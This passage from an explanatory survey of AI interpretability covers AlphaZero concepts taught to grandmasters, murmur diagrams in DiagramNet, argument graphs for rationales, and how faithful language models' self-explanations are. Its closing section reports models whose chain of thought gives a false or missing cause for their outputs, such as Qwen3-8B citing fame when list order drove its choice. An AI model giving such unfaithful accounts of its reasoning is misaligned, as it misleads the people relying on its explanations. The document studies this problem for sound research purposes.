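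The first two words communicate human concepts to the machine, so only the third is relevant to whether people can learn a machine's concept. The researchers learned from it that Gemma gives refusals low scores, which is easy to say in ordinary English. The experiment shows that people can use new words to control a model, but it doesn't show that they need new words to understand one.

### Teaching grandmasters

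Chess offers a better test, because the best programs play far beyond human level. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found strong correspondences between its internal activity and human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that people don't have.

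Researchers searched for directions in AlphaZero's activity that separated the line of play it preferred from inferior lines it had considered. Most of these directions are of no use to a human player, so the researchers kept only concepts that were both teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of the network could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones. It was novel if activity recorded from human games couldn't account for it well.

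Four grandmasters, each with a world championship title in some form of chess, first solved puzzles based on the concepts without help. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first. Some of the improvement could be due to practice or to easier puzzles, since the study had so few players and no group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions.

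These findings give some support to both sides of the dispute. The concepts were outside ordinary chess knowledge, yet people could apparently learn them, as Hewitt and colleagues would hope. But the grandmasters learned from examples, without a new word for any of the concepts. Schut and colleagues also drew graphs connecting the new concepts to familiar ones, which is closer to what Kambhampati and colleagues have in mind. The grandmasters were also some of the best players in the world, and probably needed less explanation than other people would.

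### When the label doesn't fit

A wrong verbal label can do more harm than a number, because users can base predictions on "smiling mouth" but not on "Concept 439". In the CoReX study, the largest group of photographs that the network classed as female shared the relation "eyes above smiling mouth". A reader could infer that the network will often mistake smiling men for women, but that inference would be wrong if the filter labelled "smiling mouth" actually responds to lipstick. In Barbiero and colleagues' terms, the translation would be unsound because the user's label would apply to different pictures from those the filter responds to.

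The same word may also describe what one part of a network computes but not another. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network of grandmaster strength. They could detect human concepts such as knight outposts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers. An explanation based on the early layers could use familiar terms correctly and still miss much of what determines the move.

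Asking a model to name its own concept doesn't reliably produce a name that people understand. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word to produce one-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms, one of which was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened a different model's replies, but few people would guess that "lack" meant "brief".

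The safest way to check a concept's label is to use it to predict how an edit to the image will change the network's response, then make the edit and run the network again. If removing the lipstick from a photograph changes the response but closing the mouth does not, the concept needs a new label.

### The five questions

1. **Concepts.** These methods can offer units such as "spout" that users recognise in other pictures. The names come from people or from another model, and someone has to check that they fit. CoReX's filters start without names.

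2. **Links.** Concept activation vectors and plain bottleneck models link each concept only to the class. CoReX adds spatial relations, and concept graphs add dependence between concepts. OCCAM measures what happens when a concept disappears and leaves most of the structure to the user's queries.

3. **Inference.** With relations, a user can predict the effect of rearranging the same parts. With a concept graph, she can follow a correction through to the answer. None of the evaluations described here tested whether people draw such inferences correctly about an image classifier.

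4. **Faithfulness.** A bottleneck or graph model really does compute its answer from its concept scores, though leakage can make the names misleading. CoReX's rules only imitate the network, and its masking test supports them strongly for faces and barely at all for tissue. OCCAM's edits are real experiments on the classifier, but erasing something also changes the picture in other ways.

5. **Effort.** "Eyes above nose, nose above mouth" takes a moment to read and apply. Dozens of rules about numbered filters don't, and naming the filters is work for an expert. The effort is smaller in fields whose members already share names and drawing conventions.

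## Murmur diagrams for heart diagnosis

In cardiology, doctors draw the sounds they hear through a stethoscope as simple shapes, and textbooks pair each shape with a few heart valve diseases. DiagramNet is an AI system that makes diagnoses from heart recordings and explains each one with such a drawing. Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2025) present it in *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* as a way to spare doctors the extra reasoning that most AI visualisations require.

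### Two heart sounds and a murmur

A healthy heartbeat makes two sounds, "lub" and "dub". The first, S1, comes from the mitral and tricuspid valves closing as the heart's main pumping chambers start to contract. The second, S2, comes from the aortic and pulmonic valves closing when the contraction ends. The heart pumps blood out between S1 and S2 (systole) and refills between S2 and the next S1 (diastole).

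A murmur is an extra sound made by turbulent blood flow. A valve can cause one if it doesn't open fully (stenosis) or if it leaks (regurgitation). Timing helps tell these apart. The aortic valve should be open in systole and closed in diastole, so a narrowed aortic valve causes a murmur in systole and a leaking one causes a murmur in diastole. The timing is reversed for the mitral valve.

The other clue is the murmur's shape, meaning how its loudness changes over time. CV Physiology's *Systolic and Diastolic Murmurs* gives these typical pairings:

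| When | Shape | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Systole, loudest near the middle | rises, then falls | narrowed aortic or pulmonic valve |
| All of systole | steady | leaking mitral or tricuspid valve, or a hole between the pumping chambers |
| Diastole, starting right after S2 | quickly reaches its peak, then falls | leaking aortic or pulmonic valve |
| Diastole, starting after a short delay | falls, sometimes with a brief rise at the end | narrowed mitral or tricuspid valve |

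A murmur's loudness alone is a poor guide to diagnosis. According to Healio's *Heart Murmurs Topic Review*, severe aortic stenosis can be loud in a very thin patient but inaudible in a patient with morbid obesity.

### How DiagramNet reaches a diagnosis

DiagramNet first locates the murmur in the recording and makes an initial diagnosis. For each candidate disease, it then fits the disease's characteristic shape, a piecewise linear function (a chain of straight lines), to the sound. It compares the fits and chooses a diagnosis. Peirce called this kind of reasoning abduction, which starts from an observation and looks for the hypothesis that would best explain it.

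Aortic stenosis, with its rise and fall between S1 and S2, needs two lines. If the murmur starts at time s, peaks at p and ends at e, its loudness is

a(t) = b + (h − b)(t − s)/(p − s) from s to p

a(t) = h − (h − b)(t − p)/(e − p) from p to e

where b is the loudness at either end and h is the loudness at the peak. Fitting means adjusting these numbers until the lines run as close to the recording as possible.

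Suppose five evenly spaced readings of a murmur's loudness are 2, 6, 9, 6 and 2. Aortic stenosis would produce a murmur that rises and then falls. Lines that rise from 2 to 9 and fall back to 2 pass through 2, 5.5, 9, 5.5 and 2. They miss two readings by 0.5 each, so their squared errors add up to 0.5. Mitral regurgitation would produce a steady murmur, drawn as a flat line. The best flat line is at the average loudness, 5, and its squared errors add up to 36. Aortic stenosis therefore fits far better. Mitral stenosis isn't a serious candidate, because its murmur would come after S2.

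Fit alone isn't enough to choose the diagnosis in every case. The two lines of the aortic stenosis shape form a flat line when h equals b, so this shape never fits worse than the flat mitral regurgitation shape. For nearly flat readings of 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5, a small rise and fall gives a total error of 0.5, while the best flat line gives 0.8. A system that used only fit would diagnose aortic stenosis in nearly everyone with a steady murmur. It has to limit the shapes, perhaps by requiring a minimum rise, or weigh the fit against other evidence such as the initial diagnosis.

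### What a clinician can check

The finished diagram for aortic stenosis has marks for S1 and S2 with a peak between them. Its concepts are the two heart sounds, the murmur, and the murmur's rise and fall. The diagram shows that the murmur comes between S1 and S2 and rises before it falls, but the reader must already know the medical convention that links this pattern to aortic stenosis.

A clinician can experiment with the diagram. If the lines were flat, the diagnosis should change to mitral regurgitation. If the murmur moved past S2, no form of aortic stenosis would explain it.

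She can also look for mistakes. If the system has confused S1 with S2, it will put a systolic murmur in diastole and evaluate the wrong diseases. She can check the S1 and S2 marks by feeling the patient's pulse, which comes just after S1. She can also compare the fitted lines with the recording's loudness and see whether another shape would have fit nearly as well.

A heat map over a spectrogram offers much less to check. A spectrogram plots sound, with time running across, pitch running upwards and colour showing loudness. Suppose the heat map highlights the region between S1 and S2 at 100 to 400 Hz. That would fit aortic stenosis and mitral regurgitation about equally well, since *The Evolving Stethoscope* (Nazari, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 100 to 400 Hz for the first and 60 to 400 Hz for the second. A trained reader might make out the murmur's shape in the spectrogram,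 but she still couldn't tell whether the network had used it.

The diagram doesn't show where on the chest the murmur is loudest or where else it can be heard. Healio's *Systolic Murmurs* describes the classic murmur of aortic stenosis as loudest at the aortic listening post and spreading towards the neck. The murmur sometimes also reaches the tip of the heart, which makes it hard to tell whether the mitral valve is leaking as well. A clinician with a stethoscope can add this information herself, but someone reading the diagram in another room may not have it.

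### Verbal, visual and diagrammatic formats

Lim and colleagues compare verbal, visual and diagrammatic explanations on three elements they take from Peirce: ontology, conventions for reading and rules for experimenting. The table below applies these elements to a single murmur. Only the entries for rules reflect Lim and colleagues' ratings of the formats.

| | Freely written text | Heat map on a spectrogram | Murmur diagram |
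|---|---|---|---|
| **Ontology** | whatever the writer mentions | times, pitches and degrees of importance | heart sounds, murmur, timing and shape |
| **Conventions** | ordinary language, plus any medical terms | brighter means more important | the drawing style of medical textbooks |
| **Rules** | implicit | none | explicit: each disease allows certain shapes at certain times |

Words and diagrams are less distinct than the columns suggest. "A murmur in mid-systole that rises and then falls" uses the same concepts and conventions as the drawing, and a cardiologist could reach the same conclusions from it. The drawing has the advantage that she can lay it over the recording and see where the two disagree. Both depend largely on conventions she already knows, so a sentence that follows them may well be more useful than an unfamiliar chart.

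### Accuracy and faithfulness

Lim and colleagues used 1,000 heart recordings with five possible diagnoses: a normal heart, aortic stenosis, mitral stenosis, mitral regurgitation and mitral valve prolapse, in which the valve's flaps bulge backwards. DiagramNet was right 96.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the base network, which had no diagrams.

The interpretable model was more accurate than the base network, probably because the shapes brought in medical knowledge that the base network would have had to learn from a fairly small set of recordings. So a model doesn't always have to give up accuracy to be interpretable, though people often assume it does. The result doesn't show that diagrams would help a model trained on far more data.

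The short list of diagnoses also makes the task easier than a doctor's. Aortic stenosis is the only one of the five that typically has a murmur that rises and falls in mid-systole, but in real patients a narrowed pulmonic valve can produce the same shape. A steady murmur could come from a hole between the pumping chambers, which DiagramNet can't diagnose. A murmur may therefore closely fit a diagnosis on the list even when the patient has a different disease.

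Lim and colleagues report that the murmur shapes are faithful, and that they are accurate enough to improve the diagnosis. The quality of a shape can be measured by how much the stretch of sound the system marks as a murmur overlaps with the real murmur, and by how closely the fitted lines follow the murmur's loudness. Both measurements compare the diagram with the recording, not with how the network reached its diagnosis. A network could outline a murmur perfectly while basing its diagnosis on something else, such as background noise from one clinic's equipment.

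DiagramNet's design partly guards against this, since it evaluates the shapes before it makes its final diagnosis instead of drawing them afterwards. But the initial diagnosis comes from a neural network, and how it reaches that diagnosis is hidden. A direct test would be to make a rising and falling murmur steady in a recording, keep everything else the same, and see whether the diagnosis changes from aortic stenosis to mitral regurgitation.

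### Medical students and heart sounds

Lim and colleagues showed the explanations to medical students in a qualitative study. The students preferred the murmur diagrams because they found them clinically relevant and the heat maps too technical. This preference matters because a doctor who finds an explanation irrelevant will probably ignore it. But the study did not measure whether the students diagnosed patients better, predicted DiagramNet's outputs or caught its mistakes. Students may prefer a format only because they know it from their textbooks, and the drink-driving experiments showed that an explanation can raise trust without improving predictions.

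Seeing a graph of heart sounds during training may help students learn to diagnose them by ear. Watsjold, Ilgen and colleagues (2021), in *Do you hear what you see?*, randomly assigned 135 first-year medical students to train on seven cases either with sound alone or with sound and a phonocardiogram, a graph of the sound's strength over time. The study did not involve AI. All the students then diagnosed 14 cases by ear, and 119 of them did so again a week later. Those who trained with the graphs got 68% of the diagnoses right, against 59% for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1 to 16 percentage points, so the benefit could be very small.

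For normal hearts and extra heart sounds, students who identified the right features usually got the diagnosis right too, with an average correlation of 0.83. For murmurs, the correlation was only 0.36. In the aortic stenosis case, 81% of students identified the features correctly but only 68% made the right diagnosis, and mitral regurgitation was a common wrong answer.

The checklist of features may explain this. It covered whether a murmur was systolic or diastolic and where on the chest it could be heard, but not its shape, which a murmur diagram shows. Aortic stenosis and mitral regurgitation are both systolic, so a student could complete the checklist correctly and still not know the murmur's shape, the feature that best distinguishes them.

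A raw graph of the sound, called a phonocardiogram, doesn't reliably do the same. Nazari and colleagues gave 196 third-year students ten heart sounds, each once with the graph and once without. The graph raised correct answers for S4, an extra low-pitched sound, from 68.7% to 86.7%, and it also helped with mitral stenosis. It made no clear difference for aortic stenosis, and students did worse with it on murmurs from a leaking tricuspid valve and from a hole between the pumping chambers, both of which typically stay steady through systole. The paired questions described different patients, which may explain some of these differences. Still, students have to find the murmur's outline in the graph's jagged trace. DiagramNet draws the outline for them, but nobody has yet tested whether that improves their diagnoses.

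A good test of whether murmur diagrams support reasoning would need cases that the AI gets wrong, because people can score well by copying a correct diagnosis. Grundgeiger (2025) measured how accurately people diagnosed electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) when they saw them alone, with the relevant segments marked, or with a full diagnosis in text. DiagramNet also displays its diagnosis, so high accuracy with a murmur diagram wouldn't show that anyone had reasoned with it. Some researchers also object that DiagramNet does the reasoning for the user.

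### Fields without a shared diagram

Before DiagramNet could use murmur diagrams, someone had to turn textbook drawings into functions. They had to decide which diseases to include, how many lines each shape needs and how far a real murmur may depart from the ideal. These decisions take expertise. For example, the murmur of mitral stenosis may or may not get louder again just before the first heart sound (S1).

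Developers can train and test a system on existing labels of murmur shape. *The CirCor DigiScope Dataset* (2021), a public collection of heart recordings, includes such labels for 314 patients with murmurs: 188 plateau, 63 falling, 58 diamond (rising then falling) and 5 rising only. Five examples of a rising murmur are too few to establish much.

Lending has no standard diagram of a refused application. A lender could invent one, but applicants would have to learn to read it, and most people apply for loans too rarely to make that worthwhile. Even within medicine, mainly clinicians know the conventions of murmur diagrams. A patient with aortic stenosis would need to learn about the valves and the heart sounds S1 and S2 before she could understand the peak in the diagram.

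Established conventions also limit what a system can explain. If a network learned to predict valve disease from a faint change in pitch, a diagram of loudness over time could not show that change. The designers could exclude pitch from the diagnosis, which might make it less accurate, or let the network use pitch without showing it, which would make the diagram less faithful. They could also extend the diagram, but then doctors would have to learn a new convention, much as the grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's concepts.

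### The five questions

1. **Concepts.** The heart sounds, the murmur and its shape are units that clinicians already use from one patient to the next. They are of little use to anyone without the training.

2. **Links.** The diagram displays order in time and changes in loudness. The link from a pattern to a disease comes from the reader's training, as does the reason for it, such as blood forcing its way through a narrowed valve.

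3. **Inference.** A clinician can work out which changes to the murmur would favour another disease, and she can notice when the drawing doesn't match the sound. Inferences about the patient are less safe, because diseases missing from the system's list can produce the same shapes.

4. **Faithfulness.** The fitted shapes contribute to the diagnosis, so they are more than an illustration added afterwards. How much the hidden initial diagnosis contributes is harder to know, and a close fit to the recording doesn't settle it.

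5. **Effort.** Reading a peak between two marks should take a trained clinician seconds. Most of the effort falls on the experts who formalise the shapes, and in a field with no such drawings it falls on the users too.

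## Argument graphs compared with plain text

A murmur diagram and a heat map differ in both content and form, so comparing them can't show whether drawing the links is what helps. A fairer test would change only the form. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in an experiment on rationales, the written reasons a language model gives for an answer. Some people read a rationale as ordinary text, while others saw it as a graph with a box for each claim and arrows for the links.

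### From an answer to a graph

The graph is a kind of argument map, a diagram of the reasons for and against a conclusion. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) traces these maps to nineteenth-century logic teaching. In prose, a reason and the objection to it can be pages apart, and the reader has to connect them. *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) argues that a map saves this work by placing related claims together and labelling the connection.

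Graphionale uses a language model, GPT-5.4, to build its argument graphs. Given a question and an answer, the model first writes an argument for the answer as a set of single claims. Each claim is a premise, a sub-conclusion or the conclusion, and each arrow between claims means either "supports" or "objects to". The model then shortens every claim to a few words, if possible to just a subject, a relation and an object. Users can hover over a box to read the full sentence, and they can open or close branches of the graph.

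Here is an invented puzzle of the same type. Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee ran a race with no ties. Cal finished ahead of Ana, Ana finished ahead of Ben, and Dee came last. Who came second? A text rationale might read:

> Ana came second. Cal finished ahead of Ana and Ana finished ahead of Ben, so their order is Cal, Ana, Ben. Ana would not be second if Dee had also finished ahead of her, but Dee came last.

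The graph would contain the same claims, laid out roughly like this:

```
Ana second
├─ support: order is Cal, Ana, Ben
│  ├─ support: Cal ahead of Ana
│  └─ support: Ana ahead of Ben
└─ objection: Dee ahead of Ana
   └─ objection: Dee last
```

"Dee last" is an objection to the idea that Dee beat Ana, which would be an objection to the answer. Wang and colleagues had the model turn the finished map into text with headings and bullet points, so that both groups got the same argument.

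Graphionale's arrows leave out a useful distinction between premises that support a conclusion only jointly and premises that are each enough alone. The order of the three runners follows only from both premises together, but Graphionale gives each premise its own arrow, as if either might be enough. The argument maps that Cullen and colleagues describe put claims under a shared bracket if they work only jointly. Without brackets, a graph of the lender's rule would show "high income", "low debt" and "guarantor" as three separate supports for approval, and the refused applicant could not tell that a guarantor alone is enough but high income or low debt alone is not.

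### The experiment

The study had 204 participants, each randomly assigned to graphs or text and to verbal or visual puzzles. In the verbal puzzles, people had to work out when someone had been free, use clues to put seven objects in order, or track seven objects as their owners swapped them. The visual puzzles showed a grid of shapes with one missing, and people had to choose the shape that completed the pattern.

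Participants each did 15 puzzles, ten of them hard. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the rationale, and then gave a final answer. Five of the rationales, four of them on hard puzzles, argued for a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage-point differences in final answers between people with graphs and people with text.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (followed a wrong rationale) | −14 | +11* |
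| Error correction (rejected a wrong rationale and answered correctly) | +13 | −23 |
| Under-trust (rejected a correct rationale) | +3* | +19 |
| Appropriate trust (followed correct rationales, rejected wrong ones) | +3* | −17 |

\* Not statistically significant; calculated from the published regression coefficients.

Argument graphs helped people catch wrong answers on verbal puzzles, but only on the hard ones, where over-reliance fell by 20 points and error correction rose by 18. On visual puzzles, graphs did harm at both levels of difficulty.

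The overall gain on verbal puzzles was small. On average, people with graphs followed about 0.7 fewer of the five wrong rationales but also rejected about 0.3 more of the ten correct ones, a net improvement of roughly half a puzzle in 15. A third of the rationales were wrong, so people had many errors to catch. With a model that is rarely wrong, even a slight increase in rejected correct answers could cancel out the benefit.

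### Liking the less effective format

People's ratings showed the opposite pattern. On verbal puzzles, people given graphs were less satisfied than those given text, by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale. They also found their format less usable and more demanding, and felt they had learned less. On visual puzzles, people given graphs were more satisfied, by 0.74 points, and found their format more engaging and helpful, but also more demanding. Nobody tried both formats, so these differences between groups don't show which format people would choose.

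People may have disliked the graphs on verbal puzzles partly because the graphs helped them notice mistakes in the AI's reasoning. About 23% of people who had graphs for verbal puzzles tied their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was right, compared with 6% of those who had graphs for visual puzzles. One person wrote that after catching a mistake, they no longer trusted the AI to answer correctly.

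An earlier study of book recommendations also found that people preferred a format they understood less well. Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, showed 66 people three explanations of the same recommendation: a sentence, a chart of SHAP values and a graph. The graph linked books that had readers in common and used colours for features such as genre. It was the most popular format, ranked first by 29 people and last by 13. But people scored higher on "objective understanding" with the sentence than with the graph.

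This is weaker evidence than the puzzle experiment. The understanding score measured how much people agreed with statements such as that the system had recommended the book because it was similar to their earlier choices. The sentence explanation stated almost exactly that, while with the graph people had to work it out from colours and lines. The graph's links also represented shared readership rather than reasons in an argument.

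People sometimes perform best with the format they prefer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check worked solutions to school maths problems. The group that saw the solutions as graphs was the most accurate and the most satisfied.

### Who benefits

Wang and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, which had made no clear difference in Cau and Spano's loan study. Here it made a difference on verbal puzzles, where people who scored above the median relied on wrong rationales about 20 points less with graphs than with text, while those below it showed no reliable difference. The high scorers were also the ones who rated the graphs worse than text.

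However, across the whole study, a higher need for cognition was also associated with a larger increase in rejected correct rationales among people shown graphs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general scepticism. Scepticism can't explain all of it, because correcting an error required people to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. But the gain in error correction among people with a higher need for cognition fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

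Practice might make graphs useful to more people. The participants had only a short tutorial. The students in Cullen and colleagues' study spent a 12-week seminar drawing maps of philosophical arguments, with more than five hours of exercises a week. They improved by 2.6 questions on the logical reasoning part of the US law school admission test, compared with 0.5 for students who hadn't taken the seminar, though Cullen and colleagues caution that the intensive teaching may explain some of the gain. Reading a map may help less than drawing one. *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2010) reports an experiment with 400 students, who remembered an argument better from a map than from text but did not understand it better.

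### How wrong rationales fail

Before the experiment, two coders examined 60 graphs that GPT-5.4 had built to defend wrong answers. They found three kinds of fault, and some graphs had more than one:

- **Missing evidence (17%).** The argument omits a fact that matters. In the race puzzle, it might never mention Dee.
- **False evidence (43%).** A premise contradicts the puzzle, such as "Ana ahead of Cal".
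- **Wrong inference (50%).** The premises are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An example would be "order is Ana, Cal, Ben", drawn from the two correct clues.

An argument graph should help readers most with spotting wrong inferences. The reader can take one box and the boxes that support it, assume the supports are true, and check whether the claim follows. Everything needed for this check is in one place, which is the advantage Larkin and Simon saw in diagrams. In text, the reader first has to work out which sentences a "so" or "therefore" depends on.

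The graph gives much less help with false evidence, because the reader has to check the premise against the puzzle. A neat box may also make a false premise look settled. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a system that combines graphs of a model's reasoning with automatic fact-checking. This could help readers catch false premises, but the system's user evaluation consisted of interviews with 16 people. Missing evidence is also hard to spot, because a claim the model never made has no box. In the maps Cullen and colleagues teach, a dashed border marks an unstated assumption, but someone has to notice that the assumption is missing before they can add it.

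These are reasons to expect people's performance to differ between the three faults. The published results can't confirm this because they don't break performance down by type of fault.

### Why the effect reversed

Wang and colleagues argue that a graph helps when its structure matches the structure of the problem. In a verbal puzzle, people reason from clues to intermediate conclusions to an answer, and the graph's boxes and arrows follow the same path. A visual puzzle requires comparing shapes, sizes and shades across a grid. The graph turns these comparisons into statements, so people have to keep translating between the statements and the picture. In line with this, some participants with visual puzzles asked for highlighting on the picture itself, including 12 of the 44 who commented on the text version.

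The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out another. False evidence was especially common in the visual puzzles and wrong inferences in the verbal ones, so the graph may have helped with verbal puzzles because its arrows expose wrong inferences. But the difference in errors can't explain why people with graphs rejected more of the correct rationales on visual puzzles.

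The shortened text might have made the graphs harder to follow. One of the developers' examples reduces a full sentence about how the sizes of the left-hand shapes rotate between medium, small and large to "left size: M-S-L cycle". Participants had to decode this unless they hovered over the box, while people with text read the full sentence. The visual group also spent less time on each puzzle with graphs than with text (28 seconds against 37), so they may have left boxes unread and branches closed. A graph with full sentences, or a text with the same abbreviations, would have separated the effect of the arrows from the effect of the wording.

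Wang and colleagues interpret the shorter times differently, suggesting that the graph made people feel they understood, and that this feeling replaced checking. That would explain the high ratings, but it should also have made people more likely to accept correct rationales, and they rejected them much more often. It seems more likely that people couldn't tell good rationales from bad ones.

Interactivity could also have helped on verbal puzzles, since only the graph had parts to open and explore. Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary text with three interactive formats, all of which added colour-coding and a summary of the problem. Students had to say whether a solution was correct and, if not, find the wrong step.

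| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three interactive formats beat plain text, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from splitting an argument into steps that people can move through, with or without arrows. Finding the wrong step is a better measure than the first column, because nine of the ten solutions were wrong and a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in that column, more than any group did.

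In a small pilot study, *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma gave Americans and other North Americans an argument for a wall on the US southern border. Opponents of the wall rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did when it was in prose, but this gap disappeared when it was shown as an argument map. The study also included a control that the other experiments lack, a version that looked like the map but had its claims shuffled so that the links made no sense. The gap came back with this version, so boxes and colours alone evidently didn't produce the effect. But the ratings measured attitudes, not inferences, and people rated the shuffled map about as highly as the prose, even though it no longer contained an argument.

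### A graph of the rationale, not of the model

An arrow from "Cal ahead of Ana" to "order is Cal, Ana, Ben" means that the first claim supports the second in the written argument, not that the model used the first to reach the second. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which diagrams the long reasoning texts that some models write before answering, explicitly makes no claim about how accurately those texts describe the model's underlying process.

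In Graphionale the gap is even wider, because the model received the answer before writing an argument for it. For the faulty rationales, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random and had the model defend it. The experiment therefore tested how well people can judge an argument, which is useful whether or not the argument is faithful, but it didn't test whether they could predict what the model would do on another puzzle.

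### The five questions

1. **Concepts.** The boxes use the puzzle's own terms, such as runners and finishing places, which users already know. Shortening can turn a clear sentence into a code, especially when the subject is a visual pattern.

2. **Links.** Support and objection are explicit, and this is the main difference from the text. The arrows don't distinguish reasons that work only together from reasons that are each enough.

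3. **Inference.** A user can check each step separately and work out what falls if a premise is false. If "Dee last" were wrong, for example, the objection to Ana's second place would stand again. On hard verbal puzzles, people with graphs did catch more wrong answers.

4. **Faithfulness.** The graph matches the written rationale closely. Whether the rationale matches the model's computation is a separate matter, and redrawing it as a graph adds no evidence either way.

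5. **Effort.** People found graphs more demanding than text for both kinds of puzzle, and the benefit on verbal puzzles went mainly to those who enjoy thinking. Large graphs are harder still. Felder and colleagues dropped their box-and-arrow design after a pilot with four experts, because in dense reasoning the crossing lines offered no advantage over reading from top to bottom or left to right.

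## Explanations that language models write about themselves

In the Graphionale experiment, researchers gave a language model answers to defend. More often, a language model explains its own answer. Suppose the lender has a language model read each application, and it writes to the refused applicant: "Your income is high, but so is your debt, and I would need a guarantor to make up for that. With one, I would have approved you."

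The applicant knows all the concepts in the letter, the links between them are clear, and she can infer that she would get the loan if her mother signed as guarantor. A language model can write an explanation like this for any answer to any question, so no other format is as flexible. But the letter is only useful if it describes the model accurately. Otherwise, she might be refused again even with a guarantor.

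### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, based on what came before. When someone asks for the reasons behind its answer, it produces a post-hoc explanation by continuing in the same way from that answer. It has learned from human writing that lenders worry about debt, so it can write a plausible letter that gives debt as the reason for refusing a loan, whatever actually led to the refusal.

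A chain of thought sets out intermediate steps before the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes its practical purpose as giving the model extra space to compute. The model's answer can depend on these steps, which is a reason to consider a chain of thought more faithful than a post-hoc explanation. But the steps aren't a log of the calculations inside the model, and the answer may also depend on something that doesn't appear in them. Users often see only a summary of the steps, sometimes written by a smaller model.

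In one example from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and in its chain of thought it gave the show's fame as the reason. But the show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it only 4 times in 30. A reader who believed the chain of thought would have expected the order not to matter.

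A chain of thought can also leave out the cause of the model's output without stating a false one. Another user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 attempts, and in 27 of the 30 its chain of thought didn't discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model wrote the peace-seeking version only 3 times. Its knowledge of the real Wilson apparently overrode the request.

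### Scoring an explanation by prediction

Researchers often score a model's explanations by counterfactual simulation, in which a predictor works out how the model's output will change when its input changes. The predictor is usually another language model, because people are slow and expensive. Researchers give it the original input, the model's answer and an altered input, and it predicts the new answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. They then run the original model on the altered input to see which predictions were right.

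The simulatability gain is the accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy without them. It has less room to grow when the predictor already does well, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide it by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

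Suppose a predictor gets 14 of 20 altered loan applications right without the letters and 17 with them. The gain is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15, and the NSG is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5, so the letters halved the errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse. The measure is unstable when the baseline is high. If the predictor starts with 19 of 20 right, one more correct answer raises the NSG from 0 to 1.

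Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made yes-or-no judgements about records from seven public datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, an employee would quit, or a self-driving car should swerve. Each of the 7,000 test pairs contained an original input and an altered one. Except in the driving dilemmas, the altered input was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models, including four of the 18, served as predictors.

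Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, raising average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11% to 37%. With Qwen 3 32B, for example, accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44%. This gain of 10.26 points is 35.6% of the 28.82 points between the initial accuracy and 100%, so the NSG is 35.6%. Even a perfect explanation could not have raised the NSG to 100%, because the model sometimes answers the same question differently on different runs. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%.

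NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on diabetes records but 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30.4%). In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

For the ten models with published figures, 6% to 15% of test cases were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong when they had the explanation. Some may have been wrong without it too, so this isn't a count of the errors that explanations caused.

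### How much of the gain is about the model

An explanation can improve predictions by revealing something about the model or just by providing sensible information about the task. To separate these effects, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Predictions were slightly better with the model's own explanations in all five families. For GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across the families, the replacements provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

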